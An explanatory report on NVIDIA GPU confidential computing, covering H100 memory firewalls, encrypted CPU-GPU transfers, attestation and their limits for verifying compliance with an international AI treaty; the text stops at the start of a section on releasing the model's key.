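# GPU confidential computing: what it hides from cluster operators, and whether it could support treaty verification

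## What is GPU confidential computing, and whom is it meant to keep out?

GPU confidential computing is a security feature of recent data-centre AI chips. It lets a customer run a workload on machines that another company operates without letting that company read the data, code or AI model inside. GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips that do most of the arithmetic in modern AI. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security analysis of the technology by Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), credits NVIDIA with the first commercial version, introduced with its Hopper generation of GPUs, of which the H100 is the best known. NVIDIA also supports the feature on its two later generations, Blackwell and Rubin.

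GPU confidential computing was developed for a commercial purpose, to let companies with valuable models or regulated data use other people's machines without having to trust the people who run them. But it keeps out everyone on the operator's side, including people who may have good reasons to look, such as an engineer who suspects that a customer is breaking the law or an inspector checking whether a data centre complies with an international agreement on AI.

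### How a rented GPU server is arranged

The *operator* is the company or agency that runs the data centre and its machines, and the *customer* is the party that controls the workload. They can belong to the same organisation. For example, an AI company's researchers may use a data centre run by the company's infrastructure staff.

A typical AI server holds one or two ordinary processors (CPUs), main memory and eight GPUs. The CPU runs the operating system, prepares the work and sends it to the GPUs over PCIe, the standard connection between a processor and the devices attached to it. Each GPU has its own fast memory, which holds the model while it runs.

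Cloud operators usually install a hypervisor, a program that divides one physical machine into several virtual machines. Each virtual machine behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system, and the customer rents one or more of them. The *host* is the server and the system software on it that the operator controls, including the hypervisor. Customers normally get GPUs by "pass-through", in which the hypervisor assigns a whole physical GPU to one virtual machine. It can assign all eight of the server's GPUs to the same virtual machine.

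The hypervisor assigns physical memory to each virtual machine, so it can read that memory. An administrator can do the same using the normal privileges of the job, without an exploit. Reshetova and Bilbao call the virtual machine the guest in *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, and write that the host traditionally has "unlimited access to guest data".

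Most servers can also be accessed through a baseboard management controller, a small second computer on the motherboard with its own network connection, which lets technicians repair machines remotely. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), a technician can use it to operate a virtual screen and keyboard, cut the power, replace firmware and read the GPUs' performance counters. Someone with physical access to the machine can also fit an analyser between the CPU and a GPU and record everything that crosses the connection. Chip engineers routinely use such analysers for debugging.

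Some large customers do without the hypervisor. Lambda, a GPU cloud company, reports that its largest customers rent "bare-metal" servers, whole physical machines on which they install their own software. This removes one of the operator's ways in but leaves the management controller, the technicians and the cables. In October 2026 NVIDIA launched Confidential Bare Metal for this case. Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) describes it as a way for developers of frontier models to run sensitive workloads on third-party clouds while managing their own software.

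### Data in use, and why encryption left it exposed

Security engineers distinguish between data *at rest* in storage, data *in transit* across a network, and data *in use*, which is in memory while a processor works on it. Encryption for storage and networks has been routine for years, but it does little against an administrator of the host, because a processor needs the unencrypted numbers to multiply them. Even if a customer keeps a model on an encrypted disk and sends it over an encrypted link, something has to decrypt it into memory before the GPUs can run it, and an administrator could then read it there.

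One way around this is homomorphic encryption, a family of mathematical techniques for computing directly on encrypted data. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) rates it low on speed and the size of data it can handle. By itself, it also cannot show that the machine performed the right operations. The consortium, an industry body that sets common definitions for the field, backs hardware instead. It argues that an attacker can undermine any layer of a computer from the layer below. The hypervisor sits below the virtual machine, so nothing the customer installs there can reliably keep the hypervisor out. The protection therefore has to sit below the hypervisor, in the chip.

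The hardware answer is the *trusted execution environment*, an area that the chip isolates from everyone else on the machine. The consortium's definition requires some assurance of three properties:

- Data confidentiality: outsiders cannot view data in use inside the environment.
- Data integrity: outsiders cannot add, remove or alter that data.
- Code integrity: outsiders cannot add, remove or alter the code running there.

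Integrity protection lets the customer trust the result of a computation as well as its secrecy. Secrecy of the *code* is optional in this definition. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, explains that this is because the processor needs an unencrypted program to start from. A customer with secret code can start with a small, non-secret program that then fetches the rest from encrypted storage.

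The processor features that matter most here are Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging (SEV-SNP). Both put an entire virtual machine inside a trusted execution environment, making it a *confidential virtual machine*. The processor generates a temporary key for each one and keeps it in hardware, where no software can read it. An encryption engine uses that key to encrypt data as it leaves the processor for the memory chips and decrypt it when it returns. The hypervisor can still create, pause and destroy the virtual machine, but it cannot read its contents. AMD's earlier versions of SEV concentrated on encryption, and Nertney and Mandakolathur recommend the SNP version because it also protects against tampering with memory.

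An older Intel design, Software Guard Extensions (SGX), protects only part of a program. Developers had to restructure their software to use it. ANSSI cites its lack of GPU support as one reason the industry moved to protecting whole virtual machines.

In *confidential mode*, an NVIDIA GPU blocks the host from GPU memory and encrypts traffic to and from the chip. The other end of that traffic must be a confidential virtual machine, so the CPU needs TDX or SEV. Before sending anything secret, the customer can demand *attestation*, a report signed by the hardware that identifies the chips and what is running on them.

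### Who counts as an attacker

A threat model specifies which attackers a system is supposed to withstand. The threat model for GPU confidential computing is unusual because the main potential attacker owns the machine or works for its owner. The consortium's list of possible outsiders includes the hypervisor, system administrators, the service provider, the owner of the infrastructure and anyone else with physical access to the hardware.

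Gu and colleagues assume that such an attacker controls the boot firmware, the host operating system and the hypervisor. The attacker can also watch and alter traffic between CPU and GPU, load different firmware onto the GPU, move GPUs between virtual machines or remove them from their slots. That covers most of what an operator's staff could do with ordinary tools. Reshetova and Bilbao point out that distrusting the host makes sense even if nobody there is malicious, because host software is large and trusting less code leaves an attacker less to exploit.

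GPU confidential computing is not designed to prevent denial of service. The host allocates processor time, memory and network bandwidth and can withhold them at any time, so an operator who cannot tell what a workload is doing can still shut it down.

Invasive attacks on the chip are also out of scope. An attacker with a laboratory might open the GPU's package and probe the connections inside, including those to the memory in the same package. Gu and colleagues consider this difficult and likely to destroy the chip. The consortium also excludes attacks during manufacture, such as tampering when the factory creates a chip's secret keys. ANSSI adds a related threat, an attacker with enough political power to coerce the supplier.

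Sources differ on whether the technology protects the connections between components. NVIDIA promises protection against "interposers", devices inserted into the PCIe or memory connections to read the data passing through, and the consortium likewise counts monitoring a connection as a basic physical attack that the technology should resist. ANSSI, writing mainly about CPUs, states that hardware vendors explicitly exclude physical attacks from their security targets. The sources may differ partly because they draw the line between basic and sophisticated attacks in different places. Even so, a customer should probably plan for the weaker protection, because sensitive code and data pass through the confidential virtual machine on the CPU before they reach the GPU, and the GPU's own defences do little if that machine is compromised.

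ANSSI considers confidential computing a worthwhile extra layer of defence, but not sufficient against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks. It advises customers worried about such attacks to choose a provider they trust or use their own hardware.

The consortium also aims for less than absolute security. It wants to make attacks by the machine's owner no longer "economically or logically viable", and it concedes that nation states may weigh the costs differently. That standard is sensible for a hospital worried about a curious administrator, but less reassuring if a government has physical access to the hardware.

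### What customers want to protect

An AI developer mainly wants to protect the model's *weights*, the billions of learned numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone who copies the weights and knows the model's design can run the model. The developer's clients usually want to protect the data they feed in, such as medical records, bank transactions or internal documents.

These two interests conflict. In a reference design for deploying models, NVIDIA describes the usual compromise. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers and sells access over the internet protects the weights, but the client has to send its data to those servers. Publishing the weights lets the client keep its data in-house but gives the model away. With confidential computing, the developer can ship the model in encrypted form to, say, a bank's own data centre. A separate service releases the decryption key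 to the protected environment only after checking the attestation evidence. The bank, as the operator, runs the machines but cannot read the weights, and the developer never sees the bank's data.

Regulation also gives companies a reason to use confidential computing. Nertney and Mandakolathur name the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and two American laws, HIPAA for health information and the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act for financial information. Confidential computing can support the controls that such laws require, but NVIDIA's product page acknowledges that it does not make a company compliant by itself.

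Apple is the most prominent adopter so far. In June 2026 it announced that Private Cloud Compute, the system that handles AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop, would expand from Apple's own data centres to Google's cloud. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says the system uses NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode, Intel CPUs with TDX and a Google security chip. Google operates the machines, and the design is meant to stop its staff from reading users' requests. NVIDIA promises that "no one, not even the system's builders" can look at users' data. Apple is more cautious, saying that it does not rely solely on confidential computing against attackers with privileged access. It also keeps a tamper-evident ledger of every Google machine in the system. Cohere, a developer of language models, plans to add Confidential Bare Metal to its Model Vault service, according to Sina.

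### Training, inference and an example

*Training* a model means running huge amounts of data through it and repeatedly adjusting its weights. *Inference* means using the trained model, with its weights fixed, to answer questions or do other work.

An international agreement on AI might limit large training runs because much of a new model's ability comes from them. These runs also occupy thousands of chips for weeks, which makes them easier to count than ideas or code. A limit on training could slow the arrival of more capable models while leaving people free to use existing ones. Training and inference are not completely separate, however, since some training methods have a model generate a lot of text, which is inference, and then learn from it.

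Now suppose that a customer rents 1,000 servers with eight GPUs each for 30 days, and says it is serving a chatbot. That is 8,000 GPUs and 5.76 million GPU-hours. If each GPU sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, roughly 40% of an H100's rated speed for the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, the total is

8,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 8 × 10²⁴ operations.

For comparison, the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. So the rental is big enough to train a serious model, but it is also a plausible size for running a popular chatbot, and you can't tell from the order alone which it is for.

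With confidential mode off, the operator could find out what the GPUs are doing, even if its contract forbids it. An administrator could copy part of the GPUs' memory, wait an hour and copy it again. Changes in the weights would mean training, while no change would suggest inference. With confidential mode on, each server runs one confidential virtual machine that holds all eight GPUs, and the administrator cannot read the weights. The operator still knows who is paying, which machines they have and for how long, and it can still cut the power. A *treaty verifier*, the state or international body that checks whether the parties are keeping an agreement, has even less access. If it asks the operator what the 8,000 GPUs are doing, the operator can pass on the customer's claim about the chatbot but can no longer check it by reading the machines' memory.

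## How does an H100 keep the host from reading a workload?

Even in confidential mode, everything the GPU receives passes through equipment that the operator controls. The GPU cannot read the confidential virtual machine's memory directly, because the CPU blocks every attached device from accessing it. The customer's data therefore has to travel from protected memory on the CPU to protected memory on the GPU through an area that the host can read and alter.

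The H100 protects data moving between the confidential virtual machine and the GPU much as a browser protects a connection to a bank. The two ends agree on secret keys, and the host carries only encrypted messages between them.

The simplest case is one H100 assigned to one confidential virtual machine, the arrangement Gu and colleagues tested. In this example, a customer training a language model wants to send the GPU a batch of 512 text sequences, each 4,096 tokens long. A token is a word or part of a word, stored as a number. At four bytes per token, the batch is about 8.4 million bytes.

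### Starting the GPU with signed firmware

The operator has to turn on confidential mode before the customer can send anything. The host or the server's management controller writes the setting to a small memory chip attached to the GPU, and it takes effect at the next reset. Nobody can change the mode of a running GPU, according to *Hopper Confidential Computing*, a joint talk from NVIDIA and Microsoft (Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, 2023). Although the operator controls this setting, the GPU's attestation report records the mode, so the customer can check it before sending any data.

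After the reset, the GPU's firmware erases the GPU's memory and internal state, sets up hardware firewalls, and only then opens the PCIe connection. The host therefore cannot access the GPU before the firewalls are in place.

An operator who installed modified firmware on the GPU could use it to copy the customer's data out of GPU memory. The H100 prevents this with *secure boot*, in which each piece of firmware must pass a signature check before it runs.

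The checks begin with the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), a small processor on the GPU chip that starts as soon as the power comes on. Its first instructions are in read-only memory inside the chip, so nobody can replace them with a software update. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes the next steps:

1. NVIDIA's driver, the software that controls the GPU from inside the virtual machine, tells the FSP where to find the next piece of firmware. It also supplies a cryptographic hash of that firmware, a public key and a signature.
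2. The FSP checks the signature and starts the firmware.
3. That firmware checks and loads a larger program onto the GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the rest of the GPU.

The driver leaves these firmware files in unprotected memory. The host could alter them there, but an altered file would fail the signature check. Some boards add a separate security chip that checks the FSP's firmware before the FSP's own read-only code checks it again, according to an answer on NVIDIA's developer forum (*Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller*).

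Secure boot shows that the firmware came from NVIDIA, but not that it is free of bugs. An old version with a known flaw still carries a genuine signature, so the customer also needs to know which version is running. The attestation report includes the version.

### Agreeing on keys while the host listens

The driver and the GSP now need a shared secret, but they can communicate only through the host. They use the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard protocol for authenticating hardware. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that SPDM includes a Diffie-Hellman key exchange, which lets two parties agree on a secret even if others can read their messages.

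In its classic form, everyone knows a large prime number *p* and a base *g*. The driver picks a secret number *a* and sends gᵃ mod *p*, the remainder after dividing gᵃ by *p*. The GPU picks a secret number *b* and sends gᵇ mod *p*. Each side raises the number it received to the power of its own secret, and both get the same result:

(gᵇ)ᵃ mod p = (gᵃ)ᵇ mod p = gᵃᵇ mod p.

The host sees both messages, but if the numbers are well chosen, an ordinary computer has no known practical way to work out *a*, *b* or the shared result from those messages. Newer versions apply the same principle using elliptic curves instead of this arithmetic.

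A host could still defeat an unauthenticated Diffie-Hellman exchange by posing as the GPU to the driver and as the driver to the GPU. It would agree on a different secret with each and read everything as it passed messages along. To prevent this, the driver needs evidence that a genuine H100 is at the other end. That evidence can start from a unique secret key fixed in each H100 at manufacture.

The driver and GPU use the shared secret to derive *session keys*, which last only as long as the session. Gu and colleagues counted 44 on the H100, spread across three kinds of hardware.

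| Part of the GPU | Main job in confidential mode | Session keys |
|---|---|---|
| GPU System Processor (GSP) | Manages the GPU and answers requests from the driver | 6 |
| Secure Processor (SEC2) | Checks and decrypts commands, and erases freed memory | 6 |
| Eight copy engines | Move data in and out, encrypting or decrypting it on the way | 32 |

Each copy engine has four keys, two for the customer's applications and two for the operating system. In each pair, one key encrypts data going to the GPU and the other encrypts data coming back. A leaked key therefore exposes only one kind of traffic in one direction.

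Nertney and Mandakolathur write that the hypervisor cannot access where the hardware stores its keys, and that the keys disappear when the virtual machine shuts down or the GPU resets. An operator who records the encrypted traffic and later removes the GPU from the server should therefore find no session key in it. The driver keeps its copies of the keys in the confidential virtual machine's memory, so their safety depends on how well the CPU protects that memory.

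### Moving the batch into protected memory

The batch starts in the virtual machine's private memory. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud describe how it gets to the GPU:

1. NVIDIA's driver encrypts the batch and places the result in a *staging buffer*, an area of shared memory outside the protected virtual machine.
2. One of the GPU's copy engines reads the encrypted batch from the staging buffer over PCIe.
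3. The copy engine decrypts the batch and writes it into the *compute protected region*, which makes up most of the GPU's memory.

The host can read the staging buffer and the PCIe traffic, but both contain only ciphertext. The model's weights and training program also pass through both in encrypted form. The driver does the encryption, so the customer doesn't normally have to rewrite any software.

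Independent evidence for this route is incomplete. Applications use it through CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on its GPUs, and the parts of CUDA that move the data are closed-source. Gu and colleagues replaced OpenSSL, the open-source encryption library that CUDA uses, with their own version and logged CUDA's calls to it. They saw CUDA fetch keys for the copy engines and for SEC2, which fits NVIDIA's description. But they could not follow the data all the way, and they call the rest of their account of CUDA "reasoned speculation".

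They had a better view of a smaller route, which the open-source part of the driver uses to exchange data with the GSP. Over the lifetime of one virtual machine, they intercepted 4,394 transfers on this route, 3,941 to the GPU and 453 from it. The data passing through the staging buffer was encrypted in both directions. So this route works as NVIDIA says, but outsiders still have to rely partly on NVIDIA's word about the route that carries training data and weights.

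The GPU also needs commands telling it what to do with the batch. In normal mode, the driver writes commands into memory that both the CPU and GPU can reach, puts a pointer to them in a queue and alerts the GPU. A hostile host could read those commands or point the GPU at different ones.

Gu and colleagues reconstructed the replacement for the part of the driver that automatically moves memory pages between CPU and GPU. The driver first sends SEC2 signed commands that set up 16 queues inside the compute protected region. In each queue, a fixed command decrypts the next piece of work into protected memory, the GPU runs it, and the cycle repeats. The host carries the encrypted commands but can't write valid ones of its own. Some of the bookkeeping around them remains in plaintext, and an operator can learn something from it.

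### Why copying, altering or replaying the traffic fails

The H100 uses AES-GCM, a widely used encryption method, with 256-bit keys. It splits a message into 16-byte blocks and combines each with a mask that looks random:

Cᵢ = Pᵢ ⊕ AES(K, IV, i).

Here Pᵢ is the *i*-th block of plaintext, Cᵢ is the ciphertext that the host sees, and K is the session key. IV is the *initialization vector*, a 96-bit number that changes with every message. ⊕ means "exclusive or", which flips a bit of the plaintext wherever the mask has a 1. The receiver computes the same mask and applies it again to recover the plaintext. The host can't compute the mask without K, so it can't read the data it copies from the staging buffer.

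The initialization vector must never repeat under the same key. If it did, two batches P and P′ would get identical masks, and the host could combine the two ciphertexts to cancel them out:

C ⊕ C′ = P ⊕ P′.

The driver and the copy engine each keep a counter and increase it after every message, so each message gets a new initialization vector. If two batches of training data were encrypted with the same key and initialization vector, a host that recognised one could work out the other. Training data often includes public text, so a host might recognise a batch.

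Hiding the data does not stop the host from changing it. If the host flips one bit of the ciphertext, the same bit flips in the plaintext. Nertney and Mandakolathur think such tampering is highly unlikely to have a predictable result, and worry more about silent errors. Their view seems too optimistic for this kind of encryption, because a host that knew part of the batch could replace a token in that part with another of its choice, without knowing the key.

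AES-GCM lets the receiver detect altered ciphertext by using an *authentication tag*, a short code that the sender computes from the ciphertext and the key. The receiver computes its own tag and rejects the message if the two differ. The host doesn't have the key, so it can't produce a matching tag for ciphertext it has altered.

The authentication tag assures the GPU that the batch came from the virtual machine. It would not prove to an outside inspector what the GPU had received, because the virtual machine and the GPU hold the same key and either could have produced the tag. An inspector would need a signature that only the hardware could make.

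Finally, the host could record a valid message and send it again. Suppose it captured the encrypted batch that the driver sent as message 7 and resent it as message 12 to make the model train twice on the same text. The copy engine ignores any counter value that arrives with a message and uses its own. It would check the old message against counter value 12, the tag would not match, and the transfer would fail. The same check catches messages that the host drops or delivers out of order. Gu and colleagues note that each communication channel has its own pair of counters, one for each direction, even when several channels share a copy engine's keys.

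NVIDIA (2025) warns in its release notes that a virtual copy engine can run out of initialization vectors, at which point transfers fail. A 96-bit vector has about 8 × 10²⁸ possible values, enough for a billion messages a second for more than two trillion years. Part of each vector is therefore probably fixed, which would leave fewer bits for counting.

The amount of data one key can safely encrypt is also limited, because each message gives an attacker slightly more to work with. NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing definitions* include a setting that triggers a change of keys at a chosen level of "attacker advantage", a measure of how much an attacker's chances have improved. The first general release of confidential computing could not change keys during a session, so customers had to restart the virtual machine to get new ones (NVIDIA, 2024). By August 2025 a single H100 could change keys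 while running, but the mode that joins eight of them still could not. Customers running long jobs in that mode have to plan for restarts.

### Why the GPU computes on plaintext

The batch is no longer encrypted once it is inside the compute protected region, because the GPU needs the actual numbers for its arithmetic. The forward pass through the model, the calculation of errors and the weight updates all use plaintext.

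Unlike a CPU running a confidential virtual machine, the H100 does not encrypt data that leaves the processor for the memory chips. NVIDIA says that the H100's high-bandwidth memory "is not encrypted" and that it considers this memory secure against everyday physical attack tools. The reason is that the H100's 80 GB of memory is in the same sealed package as the processor, so there is no exposed connector to tap. A server's main memory comes on removable modules, and an attacker can fit a device between a module and its socket.

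This explanation fits NVIDIA's treatment of the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, which uses memory chips outside the processor's package and, according to NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes, encrypts the traffic to them. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), a performance study, also reports that the H100 protects PCIe transfers but not its memory, and that the later B100 adds memory encryption.

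The H100 therefore relies on controlling access to its memory. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud list four main barriers:

- A firewall on the PCIe connection blocks the CPU from the whole compute protected region and from most of the GPU's control registers.
- Another firewall blocks other GPUs from reaching the region over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs.
- The copy engines can move data across the boundary of the region only with encryption switched on.
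- The arithmetic units cannot read or write anything outside the region.

The last two barriers stop data from leaking out. Suppose a bug made the customer's training program write part of the model to an address outside the protected region. The GPU would block the write and report a memory fault. Without this barrier, the plaintext could end up somewhere the host can read.

The H100 protects its memory with access control and leaves it unencrypted, so an attacker who gets past the firewalls or probes the connections inside the package can read the data there. If the memory were properly encrypted, the attacker would still need the key. Leaving it unencrypted lets the H100 use it at full speed, and NVIDIA reports that raw computing speed and memory bandwidth are the same in confidential mode as in normal mode.

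### Returning the results and wiping the GPU

After processing the batch, the GPU usually has little to send back. The updated weights stay in its memory for the next batch, and it may return only the *loss*, a number that measures how wrong the model's predictions were. The training program also periodically saves a *checkpoint*, a full copy of the weights, so training can resume after a failure.

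Data leaves the GPU by the same route in reverse. A copy engine encrypts it with the key for outgoing traffic and writes it to the staging buffer. The driver then checks and decrypts it inside the confidential virtual machine. If the customer wants to keep a checkpoint on the operator's disks, the virtual machine has to encrypt it again with a storage key, because the session keys are lost when the session ends.

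The GPU erases data during and after the job. When the program frees a block of GPU memory, the driver sends signed commands to SEC2 to overwrite the block with zeros. Gu and colleagues found that the driver splits large blocks into pieces and signs the commands for each piece. The host can see these commands, but SEC2 would reject a forged or altered one.

When the job ends, the driver shuts down and the session keys are lost. The GPU then stays locked until the host resets it, because the H100 allows the driver to load only once per boot. During the reset, the firmware erases the GPU's memory, its internal state and any remaining secrets, and the PCIe connection stays blocked until it has finished. This happens regardless of the GPU's mode before or after the reset, so an operator can't switch it back to normal mode and read the last customer's data.

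The operator can reset the GPU even in the middle of a job, but this destroys the customer's data without revealing it. The customer can also lose a session by accident if the driver is unloaded, which destroys the keys and prevents the GPU from starting a new session until it is reset. NVIDIA (2025) therefore advises customers in its operations guide to keep the driver loaded even when the GPU is idle.

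Because the reset wipes the GPU, an inspector who arrived afterward could not recover the training program or the weights from it, even with the operator's full cooperation. Any record of the job would have to come from somewhere else, such as the customer's files.

### Scanning the GPU's control registers

Gu and colleagues tested one of the firewalls directly. A GPU holds its settings and status in small storage locations called *registers*, which the host normally reads and changes through a 16 MB range of addresses. The researchers wrote a program that imitated a host trying to snoop by reading the entire range four bytes at a time (4,194,304 reads). They used it on an H100 in normal mode and again in confidential mode.

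| Result of the read | Normal mode | Confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| A non-zero value | 7.94% | 0.02% |
| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

Researchers at IBM and Ohio State University, not NVIDIA, found that about 333,000 fields returned values in normal mode but only 1,042 did in confidential mode. This is good evidence that the firewall exists and hides most of what the host could otherwise read.

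The scan can't show that the remaining fields are harmless. NVIDIA says it leaves some registers open so the operator can manage the GPU, for example by resetting it. But it has not published what most of the registers do, so the researchers could not tell whether all 1,042 serve that purpose. A field might hold a fixed version number or a value that changes with the workload, and reading it once would not distinguish the two. Gu and colleagues ask NVIDIA to explain what the exposed fields do and why the operator needs them.

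The zeros are also ambiguous, because a zero could mean that the firewall blocked the read, that no register exists at that address, or that the register contained zero. The program only read registers, so it did not test whether the host could still write to some of them. Write access could matter more than read access if a write changed how the GPU behaved.

This problem extends beyond the registers. In *About CE and SEC2*, another thread on NVIDIA's forum, a developer asked how the copy engines and SEC2 work together. The reply was "Unfortunately, we do not document these further." It is also unclear which security processor does what. Gu and colleagues found that NVIDIA and Microsoft said in a talk that the FSP sets up confidential mode and produces attestation reports, while NVIDIA's patents assigned both jobs to SEC2.

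They argue that this makes no difference to security, because both processors are inside the part of the GPU that the customer must trust anyway. That is reasonable for a customer who has already decided to trust NVIDIA. But a government that wanted to audit the design before relying on it in a treaty would need to know which processor holds which keys and what code each one runs, and the public documents don't fully explain this.

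### Switching off the performance counters

A host that can't read the data might still learn something by measuring how the GPU behaves. GPUs contain *performance counters*, which record activity such as memory accesses and work done by the arithmetic units. Programmers use them to find out why their code is slow. An operator could use them to guess what a customer is running, since training and inference make different demands on memory and arithmetic.

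In confidential mode, NVIDIA disables all of the GPU's performance counters because they could serve as a *side channel*, which leaks information through a computation's physical effects or timing. The GPU also disables JTAG, a hardware debugging connection. Nertney and Mandakolathur add that the server's management controller can no longer reach the customer's data and can read only general information about the card's health.

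Customers also lose the counters, which they need to tune their own programs. NVIDIA provides a separate development mode for this, which turns the counters back on while sending data through the same encrypted routes. NVIDIA describes the mode's security protections as disabled, so it is not safe for secret data. An operator could start the GPU in this mode without telling the customer, but a customer who checked the attestation report would see the mode listed there and know not to send the batch.

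## What does remote attestation prove about a GPU server?

The attestation report reaches the customer through equipment that the operator controls, so the customer must be able to tell a genuine report from one the operator forged. In *remote attestation*, the GPU signs the report with a key that stays inside the chip, and the customer checks the signature using certificates that lead back to NVIDIA.

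A valid GPU report identifies the chip, its firmware and its configuration, but not the AI model, data or program the customer is running. Evidence about those must come from measurements of the software in the confidential virtual machine, and it exists only if someone built that software to be measured.

### The GPU's keys and certificates

NVIDIA fuses a secret key, called the Device Identity Key, into each GPU at manufacture. It is part of the GPU's *root of trust*, the key and circuitry that all the chip's later security claims depend on. NVIDIA also issues a certificate stating that the matching public key belongs to a genuine NVIDIA GPU.

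The GPU signs its reports with another key, the *attestation key*. According to Gu and colleagues, the GPU derives this key at boot by mixing its fused secret with measurements of certain firmware. A *measurement* is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if even one bit of the original changes. In simplified form,

attestation key = f(S, H(firmware)),

where S is the fused secret, H is the hash function and f is a function that nobody can practically run backwards. If that firmware changes, the attestation key changes too.

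The *attestation verifier*, the software or service that checks the report, needs five certificates to connect the attestation key to NVIDIA:

1. The Attestation Certificate contains the public half of the attestation key. The GPU signs it with the Device Identity Key.
2. The Device Identity Certificate identifies the individual GPU.
3. The Provisioner Certificate belongs to the NVIDIA authority that signed the Device Identity Certificate.
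4. The Model Certificate covers the type of GPU.
5. The Root Certificate is NVIDIA's own, and the other four depend on it.

The GPU supplies the first two certificates in the chain and the driver supplies the rest. A compromised driver could supply a fake root with matching fake certificates below it, so the attestation verifier replaces the driver's root certificate with its own copy. It also checks with an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates. NVIDIA can revoke the certificate of a GPU whose key has leaked, but only once it knows about the leak.

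### Checking the GPU's report

The attestation verifier sends the GPU a *nonce*, a fresh random number, and the GPU includes it in the report before signing. An operator can't reuse last month's report, because it contains the wrong nonce.

The GPU's attestation report contains 64 measurement records, each with a hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or part of the configuration. It also gives the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the GPU card. NVIDIA measures selected registers that matter for security, because measuring every register and all of the GPU's memory would be impractical.

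NVIDIA publishes signed files of *reference values*, the hashes that correct firmware and settings should produce. The attestation verifier downloads the files for the reported driver and VBIOS versions, checks their signatures and compares the hashes with those the GPU reported. If they all match, the customer's software can switch the GPU to a "ready" state, which it needs before it will run programs. *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), a test of H100s on Google Cloud by the security company CENSUS, points out that the attestation report does not include this state. Someone who sees only the report therefore can't tell whether the customer went on to use the GPU.

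A GPU's measurements can differ from the expected values even if nobody has tampered with it. NVIDIA has warned that permanently turning off faulty memory channels in a Hopper GPU, a legitimate repair, changes the chip's measurements and can make attestation fail with older drivers. If one in 200 GPUs had needed this repair, 40 out of 8,000 could fail because of it. A treaty verifier should treat a failed report as a reason to investigate.

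Intel (2026) publishes a sample of the result that a customer receives after a successful check of several Blackwell GPUs. For each GPU, it includes:

- the type of chip and a unique device number
- the driver and VBIOS versions
- whether secure boot is on and debugging is off
- whether the nonce, signatures and measurements passed their checks
- the status of the certificates.

The sample has no entry for an AI model, a dataset or a program.

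Even the driver entry does not verify the driver itself. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user describes loading a modified NVIDIA driver and finding that the GPU still passed attestation. The reply explains that the GPU instead measures the firmware that the driver loads onto it. This gap is serious because the driver negotiates the session keys and encrypts the customer's data. CENSUS concludes that customers have to verify the driver through the processor's attestation.

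### The processor's report

The CPU produces its own report about the confidential virtual machine. On an Intel processor with TDX, the important fields are as follows.

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| MRSEAM | Measurement of Intel's TDX module, the software that isolates confidential virtual machines |
| MRTD | Measurement of the virtual machine's initial contents, usually its firmware |
| RTMR0 to RTMR3 | Measurements added while the virtual machine boots and runs |
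| REPORTDATA | 64 bytes chosen by software inside the virtual machine, such as a nonce |

The virtual machine gets a report that is valid only on the same physical machine. It passes the report to an Intel-signed program called a quoting enclave, which runs outside the virtual machine in its own protected area. The quoting enclave signs a version that anyone can check against Intel's certificates. AMD's procedure is similar, according to *EnclaveX* (2026), a design for confidential AI systems.

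The four RTMR registers are where evidence about a program can enter the report. Software can't overwrite them. It can only *extend* them, which combines the old value with the hash of something new:

R_new = H(R_old ‖ H(x)).

Here x is the next item to measure, such as the operating system's kernel, and ‖ means joining two values end to end. The final value depends on every item and on their order. If the virtual machine measures its kernel and then a chatbot program, an attestation verifier with the same two files can calculate the expected value. A program that loads later can't remove an earlier entry. But if nothing in the virtual machine measures the chatbot program, the register's value will be the same whether the program is there or not.

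CENSUS tried to calculate the expected values for a Google Cloud virtual machine. It matched RTMR1 exactly and reproduced MRTD with a tool from Google. It couldn't check what the firmware behind MRTD does, because Google had not published the source code, and it found no way for outsiders to reproduce MRSEAM. So a customer can confirm that the expected firmware started, but still has to trust Google and Intel about some of what that firmware does.

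### Joining the two reports

A valid CPU report and a valid GPU report don't show that the two chips are in the same server. Someone could try to pair a genuine CPU report with one relayed from a GPU in another server, so the attestation verifier needs a link between the two reports.

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes Omega, a research system that links the GPU's report to the CPU's report by putting a hash of the former in the latter. Omega also adds the customer's nonce and a hash of the public key for their encrypted connection, so the signature on the CPU's report covers all three. CENSUS instead put a hash of the server's certificate in the CPU's report, then requested the GPU's result over a connection that used the same certificate.

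Both methods rely on trustworthy software in the virtual machine to collect the GPU's report and pass it on. *C8s* (2026), a design for clusters of confidential virtual machines, therefore bases trust in the whole server on the CPU. Intel also warns that attesting only the GPU does not provide a complete confidential computing solution.

Intel sells a service that combines CPU and GPU attestation. It checks the CPU's evidence itself, normally sends the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA's attestation service, and returns a single signed result. One request can cover up to eight GPUs, enough for a typical AI server. CENSUS could not get this combined check to work on Google Cloud in April 2025, so it built its own. CENSUS also advises customers to compare Intel's result with the original CPU report, because otherwise they are trusting Intel's service instead of the hardware. During its tests, CENSUS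 found a bug in this process and reported it to Intel.

### Releasing the model's key

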